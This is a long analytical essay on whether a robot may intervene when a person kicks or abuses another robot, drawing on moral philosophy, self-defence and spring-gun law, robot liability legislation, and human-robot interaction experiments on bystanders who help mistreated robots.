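*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. 146 people in the United States read short descriptions of someone's conduct towards a robot, ranging from very bad to very good, and rated how virtuous the person was and how permissible the conduct was. If they shared Sparrow's intuition, they would condemn bad conduct more strongly than they praised equally good conduct, and the line relating the two ratings would bend. The ratings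 showed almost no such bend. For courage, one of the four virtues measured, a straight line explained 48.9% of the variation and a line with a single bend explained 49.2%. An S-shaped curve explained the most, 54.5%, and the researchers concluded that people praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

The result is tentative, because participants' answers to the three questions about permissibility were not very consistent and they only read about the robots. It also can't refute Sparrow's main claim, which is about how people ought to judge. But he said the intuition seemed fairly widely shared among his audiences at conferences and seminars, and this study gives some reason to doubt that many people outside those audiences share it.

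If Sparrow is right about failed attempts, a man whose kick is blocked has shown nearly as much vice as if he had connected. By blocking the kick, the second robot can prevent damage to the axle, but it does little for the man's character. At most it has a reason to speak, since that might lead him to ask himself what sort of person does this. Even then, he might reasonably discount a moral lecture from a machine whose owner has money at stake.

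The asymmetry also affects what the second robot should say to passers-by. On Sparrow's view, someone who lifts the fallen robot out of pity shows no virtue. Lifting it so that a wheelchair user can get past, however, helps someone who can benefit. It is therefore better, and more honest, for the second robot to mention the blocked pavement or the waiting customer than the fallen robot's feelings.

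### People who have to watch

In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people, mostly young adults, one of four 11-second videos. In each, a man shoved a victim against a table and suffocated the victim with a plastic bag, then with a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot called NAO that the researchers presented as male or female. Participants found the abuse of the robot distressing, though less so than the abuse of a human. People who had recently been targets of psychological aggression tended to be more distressed, whichever victim they saw.

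Witnesses' distress matters, but it is a weak reason to stop someone. Sparrow points out that anything a person does may upset someone, even if it is clearly right. Some people have always been upset to see a mixed-race couple holding hands, but nobody should send a robot to separate the couple. If a witness is upset only because they disapprove of the kick, we still have to ask whether the disapproval is justified, which leads back to the arguments about property and character.

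People can be distressed by robot mistreatment without disapproving of it. A woman whose former partner used to shove her against furniture may find a video of a robot being mistreated hard to watch because it resembles what happened to her, whatever she thinks about robots. That gives her a stronger claim to have the mistreatment stopped than someone who is merely offended. But kicking a delivery robot looks much less like assaulting a person than strangling a humanoid does. A robot that intervenes by shouting at an aggressive man could also make things worse for her by turning the scene into a confrontation.

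### Robots that people see as female

People assign genders to robots based on names, voices and body shapes, sometimes when the designers intended none. Garcia Goo and colleagues also argue that when a man abuses a robot that people see as female and suffers no consequences, he may reinforce the idea that men can treat women that way. They warn that such abuse could become a "sexist tool" for maintaining men's dominance. They want designers to prevent it where possible, and otherwise to make sure that the robot's response doesn't seem to condone it.

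Their experiment provides only background for this argument. Participants who scored high on hostile sexism were more likely to find the abuse funny, and men found the abuse of the robot funnier than other participants did. But participants were also more distressed when the victim was presented as female, which would be surprising if they already regarded such abuse as normal. Nobody measured how participants treated women afterwards, so the claim that abusing these robots reinforces violence against women has the same gap as Kant's argument, though the harm it predicts is even more serious.

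Sparrow imagines someone who treats "male" robots well and "female" ones badly, and thinks this is sexist whatever happens later. But it takes a pattern of behaviour to show this, and a robot that comes across mistreatment on a pavement sees only one incident. A company could look for patterns by pooling recordings from its whole fleet, but it would then be keeping files on the characters of passers-by, which is a lot of surveillance for evidence of sexism towards machines.

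The argument is most persuasive when a customer shouts sexual insults at a humanoid receptionist with a woman's name and voice in front of female staff. Those women have to work there, and if nobody objects, they may reasonably conclude that their employer lets customers talk this way. A second robot could say that such language is not acceptable, though a human manager could say it with more authority. The argument is weak for a delivery robot without a name or a voice.

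### The person who is stopped

The property argument can also count against intervention. If a man buys a robot dog and smashes it in his garden, he has damaged only his own property. Flattery notes that laws based on the Kantian argument would restrict him anyway, as animal abuse laws would if the dog were real. But animal abuse laws usually rest on the animal's suffering. Without a victim, the state would be restricting what a man does with his own machine because of a hardening effect that nobody has demonstrated. The case for a neighbour's robot interfering is even weaker.

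People in public also have an interest in not having to rearrange their lives around machines. In Carnegie Council's *What Robots Represent and Why it Matters, with Robert Sparrow*, Sparrow observes that designing a robot also involves designing its user. Factories usually fence off their production lines, which restricts people's freedom so that the robots can work, though the workers at least have a job there. A second robot that parks in front of a pedestrian restricts freedom in much the same way, but the pedestrian never agreed to share the pavement with robots.

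Protesters have a stronger claim. Carolyn Marvin blocks delivery robots in Philadelphia without breaking them, so the company can complain about delay but not about damage. If a second robot boxed her in, the company would be using its machines to win a political dispute. Even a silent recording could burden her, because the company would have a record of who opposes it. Someone who smashes a robot in protest has a weaker claim, since objecting to delivery vans doesn't entitle anyone to slash their tyres. But that person still has an interest in having a court deal with them instead of another of the company's robots.

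Sparrow goes further when the robot belongs to the police or the army. He was writing after a young woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head, a model that the Russian military reportedly uses too. He suggests that as states deploy robots to spy on people and police them, suspicion and occasional hostility towards robots in shared spaces may be a sign of healthy democracy. He concludes that thinking about character might give us reason to control our tempers with machines, or to give police and military robots in public streets "the boot". That could mean kicking them or getting rid of them. Getting rid of them is easier to defend, since a city council can remove the robots altogether, while a kick can damage public property and injure a bystander.

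Still, the remark shows that what people gain or lose depends heavily on whose robot it is. When one police robot protects another, the state is protecting its surveillance equipment from the people it watches. Those people need some way to object, and a robot that treated every hostile gesture as abuse would take one away.

### Which responses each interest could support

These interests support different levels of response, and most of them run out well before force.

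| Interest | Levels it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's property | Record, report, object; obstruct if damage is continuing | The owner may consent, and money can usually repair the loss |
| The customer's delivery | Report, appeal to people nearby | A replacement delivery would do as well |
| The kicker's habits and character | Object | Evidence of carry-over is thin, and blocking a kick doesn't remove the wish to kick |
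| Witnesses' distress | Report, a calm objection | Distress alone proves too much, and a loud response may add to it |
| Women's standing and safety | Object | Nobody has measured the effect on violence, and it hardly applies to robots without a gendered appearance |

Obstruction has the narrowest support, because only the owner benefits much from it, and only while someone is still doing damage. A robot might be justified in parking in the way of a man who is jumping on a fallen robot, if this puts nobody at risk, but it would not be justified in doing so to Marvin, who damages nothing.

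Protecting the owner's property would be almost the only justification for a robot to use force. The customer can get another lunch, being rammed by a robot doesn't make anyone kinder, and most witnesses would presumably be more upset to see a robot injure a man than to see him kick one.

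## Whether a robot may defend another robot: the ethics and law of defence

It is normally wrong to grab a man without his consent, but it can be acceptable to pull him off someone he is beating. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out in some detail why this is so and under what conditions. A second robot may block or push a person who is kicking a delivery robot only if those conditions hold or there is a good reason to relax them.

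Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, describe each case of defence by naming the threat, the protector and the protectee, in that order. A woman who fights off a mugger is (human, human, self), and a shopkeeper who defends his stock is (human, human, property). The pavement case is (human, robot, property) if the fallen robot is only a machine, and (human, robot, other) if its interests count for their own sake. They list no legally established combination in which a robot is the protector, and they suspect that the law would give a robot much less latitude than it gives people who protect themselves.

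### Four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with the attacker's liability. An attacker is liable to a harm if he lacks his usual right against it, so that the person who inflicts it doesn't wrong him. A man who tries to murder someone out of jealousy can't complain if his victim injures him, or claim compensation. But if somebody diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, the one person keeps all his rights, and only a much greater good can justify overriding them.

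Philosophers disagree about what makes an attacker liable to defensive force. Some think he must be to blame for the threat, and others think moral responsibility is enough. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that even a man blown down a well by the wind is liable if he is about to crush someone at the bottom. A man who deliberately kicks a company's robot is liable on all these views, while a pedestrian who trips over it would be liable, if at all, only on Thomson's. A technician who tips the robot over to repair it threatens nobody's rights.

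Defence must also be proportionate, meaning its bad effects must not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman is about to slap another for spilling tomato juice on her carpet. The victim has to put up with the slap if she can stop it only with a flamethrower. Jeff McMahan distinguishes harm to people who are liable to it from harm to people who aren't. The limit is far stricter for those who aren't liable, such as a passer-by whom the second robot knocks over on its way to the kicker.

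The necessity condition requires the defender to compare the available ways of stopping the threat. On one influential view, the right choice is the one that does the least harm, with harm to a liable attacker counting for less than harm to anyone else. The chances of success matter too. Killing an attacker probably counts as necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking the attacker's arm has only a 10% chance, but perhaps not if breaking the arm has a 70% chance.

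The fourth condition, imminence, matters most in law. Zhu and colleagues explain that the harm must be under way or about to happen, so force used too early or too late is not self-defence. Legal scholars have debated whether imminence is a good test of necessity, but courts have kept it.

### Defending a machine that somebody owns

If the fallen robot is property, the kicker violates the company's rights and is liable to some interference. The potential losses are a dented panel, perhaps a broken axle, and the lunch the robot was carrying.

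In the pavement case, the first robot is already on its side by the time the second can react. If the man then walks away, there is no attack left to defend against, and driving after him would be retaliation. It would still make sense for the second robot to record and report the attack. It could also ask passers-by to help lift the first robot, since that doesn't interfere with the man.

Objecting to the man counts as defence only if he might kick again. It embarrasses him a little, which is proportionate even when he might damage only a panel, but it may not work. The Business Times reports that three hours after Jag Gonzalez rescued the fallen robot in Los Angeles, he found a man kicking it on another corner and tried to stop him. The man crouched down, looked into the robot's LED eyes, said "You suck" and kicked it again. A recorded message might well do no better than a person at the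 scene.

When an objection fails, it is easier to argue that obstruction is necessary, but not that it is proportionate. Parking between the man and the robot imposes little on him while he is still kicking, provided he can walk away. But the second robot would be detaining him if he had a wall behind him, or endangering him if he had a road behind him, and neither is proportionate to protecting an axle.

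Even if driving into the man's legs were the only way to prevent the next kick, it would be disproportionate, like the flamethrower, because he could fall and break a wrist, while the company can buy another axle. A gentle nudge is harder to rule out, since people may use some force to protect their property. But even a nudge meant to be gentle could make him fall if the robot misjudged his balance or footing.

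The company also decides which alternatives its robots have. The encyclopedia discusses a man who destroys his Taser and then argues that he had to shoot his attacker because he had no other weapon. A company that left out loudspeakers to save money, then let its robots push people because they couldn't speak, would be in a similar position. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's earlier choices make the defence harder to justify only when the attacker isn't culpable. On his view, the missing loudspeaker wouldn't strengthen a vandal's complaint about being pushed, but it would strengthen the complaint of a passer-by who had stumbled into the robot. A company can't know in advance which kind of person its robots will meet, so it should fit loudspeakers.

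Several theorists add that nobody may defend a victim who validly refuses help. Here the victim is the robot's owner, so if that company wants its staff to handle confrontations, another firm's robot should not confront people on its behalf.

### Defending a being that can suffer

Suppose instead that the robot feels a kick about as much as a dog would. Most accounts of liability require the attacker to threaten somebody's rights, which is a problem if animals and dog-like robots have none. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich argued in 2025 that the attacker need only act impermissibly, all things considered. On that view, a man could be liable for kicking a dog even if dogs have no rights. He could also be liable for kicking his own robot, so owning it would no longer protect him from interference.

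Even if the kicked robot has moral status, a single kick is over before the second robot can do anything, and chasing the man would still be retaliation. But if he is about to kick again, stopping him prevents pain as well as repair costs, so obstructing him becomes fairly easy to justify, even if it delays him for several minutes. Most of us would accept a shove to stop a man kicking a dog, so we should probably accept one here too, if the second robot could do it safely. Breaking his leg would still be far too much. If the kicked robot had the standing of a person, the limits on force would be closer to those for defending a human from assault.

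All this depends on somebody being right about what the robot can feel. The encyclopedia gives the case of a homeowner who has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she takes aim at him, mistaking him for the murderer. She isn't to blame for the mistake, but on the view that liability depends on responsibility, she, not the twin, becomes liable to defensive harm, because she chose to act on a belief that might be false.

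A company that has its robots use force because it believes they can suffer takes a similar risk with other people's safety. If the robots can't suffer, it has treated a man who dented a panel as though he had hurt somebody. The company can avoid most of this risk by choosing responses that would be acceptable even if the robot felt nothing. Its robots could still record, report, appeal for help, object and sometimes obstruct. Only the case for prolonged obstruction and force depends on the robot's moral status.

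Consent also works differently when the victim is a robot. A robot with an adult's understanding could refuse to be defended, but if it had the mind of a mouse, its refusal would not be valid and the company would have to decide on its behalf, as owners do for pets.

If robots had moral status, defending them could also be a duty, not just permissible. People are usually free not to defend themselves, but many philosophers think they have a duty to defend an innocent victim when doing so doesn't demand too much of them. A company that believed its robots could suffer would find it hard to justify treating reports of cruelty as optional, since sending one takes almost no effort.

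### The argument from repair and replacement

*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a theory of robots as defenders, but it leaves out the pavement case. It defines robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care who faces an immediate threat of physical danger from an attacker and cannot retreat safely. It excludes a robot that defends only itself, "since robots can be repaired or replaced", and describes danger to human beings as the more important and interesting case.

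This is partly their choice of subject, so it would be unfair to treat it as a complete argument against protecting robots. But their reason applies equally to defending a second robot, because it depends on what is being attacked and not on who protects it. If a company can replace a robot instead of having it defend itself, it can also replace the robot instead of having another one defend it.

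Cooney and colleagues also use this point to support robot defenders, saying that because people can repair or replace a robot, it probably wouldn't be afraid to confront a violent attacker. But the same fact leaves little reason to send a robot to defend another robot. A company could sensibly send a robot to stand between an attacker and a woman on the pavement, and still refuse to send it to do the same for another robot.

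Some robots are hard to replace. A laboratory may have only one prototype, with months of unsaved measurements on board, and an artist may have built a robot that nobody could reproduce. The owner of such a robot has a stronger case for using alarms, guards and obstruction, because the property is more valuable, but the robot is still property and not a victim. Museums also own irreplaceable things, and they may not maim a visitor who attacks a painting.

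The argument fails more clearly when a person depends on the robot. If somebody kicks a robot that is steadying an old man on a staircase, replacing the robot tomorrow won't stop the man from falling now. But a second robot that stepped in would be protecting the man, which is the case Cooney and colleagues set out to study. If the first robot were only bringing his groceries, replacing it later would be enough.

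It also fails if the robot can suffer, since replacing an axle doesn't undo the pain of the kick. This is the only exception in which the robot's own interests justify the defence, and it applies only if the robot has interests, which is doubtful.

The fact that a robot can be replaced is mainly a reason not to use force to defend it. Cooney and colleagues mention several milder things a robot could do during an attack on a person, including sounding an alarm, documenting the crime and distracting the attacker. A robot could still reasonably film somebody breaking another robot, even if a company can replace the broken one.

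### Guarding property with a machine

American law has dealt with machines that guard property, mostly shotguns. *Katko v. Briney* (Moore, 1971), an Iowa Supreme Court judgment, concerned an empty farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. The owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a 20-gauge shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire when somebody opened the bedroom door. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion.

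Five weeks later Marvin Katko opened the door, looking for old bottles and fruit jars to steal. The shot blew away much of his lower leg. He had pleaded guilty to larceny, but a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

The trial judge had told the jury that people may use reasonable force to protect their property, but not force that will kill or inflict great bodily injury. Moore supported this with a passage from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. According to the passage, a possessor of land may not use force that is likely to cause death or serious harm to stop someone from entering it or meddling with his belongings, unless the intruder threatens people's lives or limbs. He also may not use a mechanical device to do what he would not be allowed to do in person, even if he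 posts a warning.

We can apply this test to the pavement case by picturing an employee in the second robot's place. She may not break the kicker's leg to save an axle, so the company may not have a robot do it either. She could probably take hold of his arm while he was still kicking, but that doesn't mean the robot may do something similar, because the test only sets an upper limit on what machines may do. A robot in Philadelphia also has less freedom than she does, since Pennsylvania requires it to yield to pedestrians.

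The limit may also be lower than it looks. A bump that bruises a student could break the hip of a 78-year-old protester like Carolyn Marvin. A company whose robots push people of all ages would find it hard to argue that serious harm was unlikely.

Unlike a spring gun, a delivery robot could warn people and stop, and with cameras it might recognise a policeman. Among the cases Moore lists, a spring gun in Virginia killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop, and one at a Missouri chili stand killed a boy. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) raised the comparison with modern machines. These differences are important, but the main reason for the rule is that human life and limb are worth more than property, and even a robot that never mistook a technician for a vandal would be risking a person's leg to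 protect an axle.

One judge, Larson, dissented. He would have held the Brineys liable only for negligence unless they had intended to kill or seriously injure someone, and both had said they only wanted to scare intruders off. A delivery company might prefer his rule, but its software settings would be evidence of how hard it meant its robots to hit people.

Iowa has since made it a crime to set such devices. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) applies to anyone who sets a trap "in any place" if the trap is meant for a person to spring and can cause serious injury. It is an open question whether a robot that responds to a kick would count as a trap in court.

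### Who answers for the second robot

If the second robot injures someone, the injured person will seek compensation from the company, because the robot has no money and can't be a defendant. California has been making companies' responsibility for driverless cars more explicit. According to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, police have been able to cite the company since July 2026 when one of its cars commits a moving violation, although the law sets no specific penalties for repeated notices. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a second law, in force from July 2028, that penalizes companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Both laws are about traffic, but the second shows that a company may have to pay even if its machine only blocks the way.

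A company may also get less sympathy than a human defender. In GE's *Robot law preventing serious and subtle threats*, the law professor Michael Froomkin explains that self-defence involves a split-second decision, which a person has to make as well as a normal person could. The company decides months earlier, in an office, with lawyers available. Moore quotes a similar complaint from the US Supreme Court, that people who set spring guns have "expected the trespasser and prepared an injury".

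Massachusetts legislators have considered going further. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes a bill, H.5444, that would ban weapons on robots and prohibit people from using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone. Offenders would face criminal penalties, and the people they harmed could sue. By June 2026, the bill had passed the House by 155 votes to 1 and was before a Senate committee. Under the bill, a company could face penalties or lawsuits if its robot boxed in someone who was kicking another robot, and perhaps also if its robot shouted at him while swinging its arm.

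These measures restrict robots and their operators. People who attack robots already face the ordinary law on property damage, and police can sometimes act even when nothing is broken, as they did when they arrested Marvin. She had assumed that her rights outranked the robot's, she told CNN's Sottile (2026) in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*. Her arrest doesn't show that the robot has rights against her, but it weakens the case for having robots confront people, because if a report can bring the police, the company will struggle to show that its robot had to act.

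Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law at the University of Washington, has suggested that attacking a robot might differ from attacking other property. If someone tries to vandalise a human-like robot and injures a person instead, Calo thinks there is an argument for transferring the attacker's intent, which means treating him as though he had meant to hit the person. He contrasts this with someone who was vandalising a wall. His suggestion would protect people near robots without giving the robots any rights.

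### When the kicker may hit back

A robot that approaches someone to protect another robot may give that person a legal right to destroy it. Zhu and colleagues explain that self-defence in American law requires a proportionate response and a reasonable belief, which can be mistaken, that physical harm is imminent. They also point out that a robot is property, with no right to preserve itself, so a person may be justified in destroying one even when the threat is fairly minor.

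In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a robot quietly follows someone walking home alone at night, keeping what its designers consider a safe distance. When it speeds up, only to overtake, the person takes fright and attacks it. Zhu and colleagues think the attack would be justified. A man who has just kicked a robot has a much better reason to be afraid if another robot drives straight at him.

A man who kicks a robot is the attacker, and an attacker normally has no right to resist justified defence. But if a second robot rams him to save a panel on the first, its response is disproportionate, and he isn't liable to that much harm. Withdrawing may help him too. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man came at him with a knife. The court found that stepping back had restored Rowe's right to defend himself. A man who kicks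 a robot, steps away and then sees another one driving at his legs could make a similar argument, and could add that he kicked a robot rather than a person.

He would have a weaker case if he had kicked the first robot to lure in the second and smash it on camera. Kimberly Ferzan argues that people who deliberately create a need for self-defence lose the right to defend themselves against the response they predicted. A rescuer in Gonzalez's position would have the strongest case, because he would have done nothing to lose any of his rights if a robot mistook him for the attacker and drove at him.

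The more forcefully a robot intervenes, the greater the risk that someone will have good grounds to break it. Filming alone is unlikely to provide such grounds. In Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, Calo says that tort law generally "frowns on self-help", and that someone who destroys a drone would probably need to show a physical threat to a person or perhaps to property. According to Zhu and colleagues, American common law has not accepted invasion of privacy as a ground for self-defence.

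The law on filming is less settled than this suggests. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, argue that the law may sometimes treat a person's fear of robot spying as reasonable even when it is mistaken. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they suggest marking drones so that people can see what the drones can do. A label saying that a robot has a camera but cannot push anyone might stop some people from breaking it.

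Objecting and obstructing are riskier because the robot has to turn towards the person or move closer. Few people know what a reversing robot is about to do, though they would understand a person stepping back with raised hands. Zhu and colleagues describe a legged robot that bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers intended this as a safe response, but the person finds it so strange that they feel more threatened.

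Froomkin describes a stricter balance than Zhu and colleagues do. In the GE interview, he says that people may damage a drone only if its value is roughly in line with the harm it threatens, so "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it". This rule could protect an expensive robot from someone who merely dislikes being filmed. It would give little protection to a robot that was about to knock someone over, since an injury such as a broken hip would outweigh the value of most delivery robots.

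So an intervention could easily leave the company with two damaged robots and a claim for only the first. Zhu and colleagues recommend that robotics companies tell the public that a person's safety always matters more than a robot's in any physical conflict, even if the robot is destroyed. A company that made this promise could hardly let one robot drive into a man's legs to save another.

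## Laboratory experiments on bystanders, human and robot

A robot that isn't allowed to push anyone can still try to get a person to step in. In the pavement case, the second robot could ask passers-by for help, or act in a way that makes them want to help, and leave any confrontation to them. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in laboratories and online, mostly with small robots and rarely with a second robot present.

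### Sad robots at a table

Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to the pavement case, reported in *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*. Thirty participants at Yale University each built structures out of wooden blocks with a confederate and three Cozmos, the toy robot that Tan and colleagues had used two years earlier. The robots seemed to act on their own but followed a script, in which the yellow one occasionally made mistakes.

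According to IEEE Spectrum, the confederate responded to these mistakes with escalating abuse, calling the yellow robot "stupid", pushing its head down, shaking it and throwing it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot showed a sad face and shut down for ten seconds. For some participants, the other two robots did nothing. For the rest, they turned towards the yellow robot and played sad animations, and the confederate remarked that they "looked sad for him".

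The researchers sorted participants' reactions into strong and weak interventions. Strong ones included physically interrupting the abuse, acting in advance to prevent it, telling the confederate to stop, and saying something to make the confederate reconsider, such as "You hurt its feelings". Weak ones included touching the robot afterwards to check on it and comforting it by saying "It's OK yellow". The distinction makes sense because comforting the robot afterwards doesn't stop the abuse. But the strong category also included a cry of "Noooo", which may be a reflex rather than an attempt to stop anyone.

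Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots looked sad. Some acted before the abuse began. Yale Daily News reports that they changed how the group did the task to keep the robot from doing something that might provoke more mistreatment.

The reasons people gave for not intervening give a rough idea of the size of the difference. Six saw no need to intervene, because robots have no feelings or because the abuse wouldn't break the robot. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the confederate, and two worried about disrupting the task. If nobody gave more than one reason, 13 of the 30 participants didn't intervene, nine who saw the passive robots and four who saw the sad ones. A gap of five people is encouraging, but it would have been much smaller if two or three participants had been in a different mood.

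### The confederate's remark

The experiment can't separate the effect of the robots' sad animations from the effect of the remark that they "looked sad for him." Participants in the sad condition saw two robots react and also heard a person make that remark, while the other participants saw robots that did nothing and heard no such remark.

The remark may only have made sure that people noticed the animations, since Cozmo is small and somebody busy with wooden blocks could easily miss its face. But the remark also came from the abuser, and a person who notices that the other robots look sad and carries on anyway seems crueller than one who hasn't noticed. Mentioning sadness also makes the robots' feelings normal to talk about, which may have helped a shy participant to object. An extra group that saw the animations without any commentary would have settled much of this. Passers-by on a pavement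 will hear no commentary, so the result is at best weak evidence that a sad delivery robot would move them to act.

### Why people may have stepped in

The researchers expected the sad robots to work by making people feel more empathy for the victim, but participants in both conditions reported similar empathy for the yellow robot and saw its treatment as about equally bad. The researchers suggested three possible explanations to IEEE Spectrum.

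- **Subconscious empathy.** People often pick up and mirror others' reactions without realising it, so the sad robots may have stirred an empathy that participants didn't notice. A questionnaire can't detect a feeling that people don't notice, which makes this explanation hard to refute but also leaves it without much support.
- **Group dynamics.** The participant, the confederate and the robots were a team, and throwing a teammate across the table did nothing for the building work. Sad robots may have made this conflict more obvious and the confederate more of an outsider, whom people find it easier to oppose.
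- **Conformity by omission.** People sometimes hold back from what they would normally do because nobody else in their group is doing it. On this account, participants were already inclined to help the yellow robot, and seeing two robots ignore the abuse discouraged them.

If group dynamics explain the result, the effect may not carry over to the street, where a passer-by shares no task with a pair of delivery robots. If the explanation is conformity by omission, a robot that rolls past a fallen one might make people less likely to help than if it were absent, so telling robots to ignore mistreatment would not make them neutral. The experiment had no condition without bystander robots, so it can't show whether sad robots encouraged people to help or passive robots discouraged them. Marynel Vázquez, who led the team, told Yale Daily News that they did not know which psychological mechanism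 was at work.

In a pilot version of the experiment, the yellow robot destroyed a structure that the participant and the confederate had built. One participant then followed the confederate's example and mildly mistreated a robot, so the researchers made the robot's scripted mistakes less drastic. Vázquez concluded that people are unlikely to help a robot, and may turn against it, once its errors pass a certain threshold. Running over someone's foot would probably put a delivery robot past that threshold.

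### How people respond without a second robot

Tan and colleagues used only one robot in their 2018 experiment, so their results show what people do when no other robot prompts them. They analysed sessions with 48 adults. Each participant learned Braille symbols on a tablet alongside a 24-year-old male confederate, who kept getting the answers wrong and took out his frustration on the robot, Cozmo. The experimenter left the room beforehand so that her authority wouldn't affect how people behaved. In the first round the abuse was only verbal, and in the second it was physical too.

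The researchers varied how the robot reacted to people's answers and to abuse, which gave six combinations with eight people in each. The robot was either "empathetic", reacting happily to right answers and sadly to wrong ones, or indifferent to how people did. When the confederate abused it, it did nothing, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or displayed sadness in the first round and anger in the second.

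Of the 48 participants, 27 verbally discouraged the abuse, and 45 set the robot upright after the confederate knocked it over. Thirty-eight did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had left the room. But nobody explicitly told him to stop. The closest anyone came was to say "You probably shouldn't do that" or to ask whether the robot really bothered him that much.

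These rates aren't really comparable with the lower figure from research on school bullying, which Tan and colleagues cite as finding that children spontaneously step in during 20 to 25% of episodes. The bullying research counted episodes, while Tan and colleagues counted people who each had several chances to speak up, in a quiet room, against a man who posed no threat to them. The confederate in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), who insulted a robot or a computer in front of small groups, was also a fairly mild opponent. He was six feet two inches tall but never got physical with anyone. Passers-by who find a drunk man kicking a delivery robot can't be sure that he won't attack them too.

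Most participants preferred to help the robot without confronting the man. Half of those who worked with the indifferent robot moved it, compared with four of the 24 who worked with the empathetic one. The researchers think people felt freer to move a robot that had no clear role in the task. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* describes a milder version of this preference in a study at Imperial College London. When an AI bot was left out of a virtual ball game, people tended to pass it the ball, which made up for the exclusion without accusing anyone.

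The emotional display did not make people more likely to intervene. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may have seemed able to take care of itself. Five of the reasons participants gave for stepping in or righting the robot were that it was annoying, and all five came from people who had seen the emotional display.

Participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 on a seven-point scale when the robot shut down, compared with 5.13 when it displayed emotion and 5.06 when it did not react. The shutdown also distressed them more than the emotional display did. Vázquez, who worked on both experiments, now advises companies to have a mistreated robot express sadness and shut down for a few seconds. This advice is based on how people felt, since shutting down did not measurably change how many of them intervened. With eight people in each combination of conditions, the experiment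 could have missed a modest effect, although the researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,200 participants to find any difference in how people righted the robot.

People's reasons for helping were more varied than the word "empathy" suggests:

| Reason for stepping in or righting the robot | Responses |
|---|---|
| Felt bad for the robot | 18 |
| Wanted it to work | 14 |
| The treatment didn't seem right | 11 |
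| For the good of the experiment | 10 |
| Didn't want it to break | 9 |
| Wanted things orderly | 6 |
| The robot was annoying | 5 |

Pity was the most common single reason, but people also cared about the task, the repair bill and a tidy table. Tan and colleagues note that robots without social features could draw on these practical motives.

Bystanders who didn't intervene often thought the mistreatment was none of their business. "How someone treats an object is their own business," one wrote. Another assumed that somebody else would be watching. That assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot, which has cameras and an operator, and it would be even more reasonable if a second robot with its own cameras were there.

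### When other people are watching

Both experiments put a single bystander in a room with the abuser, whereas a city pavement may have twenty. Psychologists have long found that people are less likely to help someone when others are present, which they call the bystander effect. *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, Korbanka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also applies when a robot needs help. The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

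*The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* reports an experiment with 401 participants in which people were less likely to help a robot in need when bystanders were present than when they were alone. A second experiment, with 616 participants, used more realistic video scenes and added a human victim for comparison. Bystanders again reduced people's willingness to help, by about as much for a human victim as for a robot.

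These studies are much larger than the Yale experiment, but their measure is weaker because they recorded only what people say they would do. The title of the researchers' dataset, *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), refers to these as "helping intentions". In Tan and colleagues' experiment, even people's reports of what they had just done were unreliable. Nineteen participants who said they had not intervened had set the robot upright. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, adds that online participants in the first experiment may have guessed its purpose because the bystander effect is so well known.

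Being in need is also different from being under attack. *Helping Robots in the Presence of Bystanders*, an earlier online study by the same group (Papenmeier, Korbanka and colleagues), was concerned with robots that get stuck and depend on people to free them. Stepping between a robot and a man kicking it is more dangerous than freeing a stuck robot, so intentions to help could easily be lower. But an attack is also harder to overlook than a stuck wheel, and psychologists would need to test whether the danger or the visibility matters more.

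Nobody has shown whether a second robot would count as another bystander. If it did, its silent presence would reduce help, as we would also expect from conformity by omission. The robot could try to counter this by addressing one person, such as the woman in the red coat, since people find it harder to leave a direct request to others. But that would also pressure her in front of a crowd and, if he is still there, the man who mistreated the other robot.

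How a robot asks for help makes some difference. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), robots asked plainly, playfully or with a sad face. Nine participants said they helped because the sad face made them feel empathy. Eleven gave no particular reason for responding to the plain request and treated helping as natural, as long as it took little effort or they weren't in a hurry. But four said they might stop responding to plain requests if they met the robot often, and six were less willing to help if they had to push it. Picking up a toy takes little effort, so we can't infer much from the 45 people who righted Cozmo about how many would lift a delivery robot back onto its wheels.

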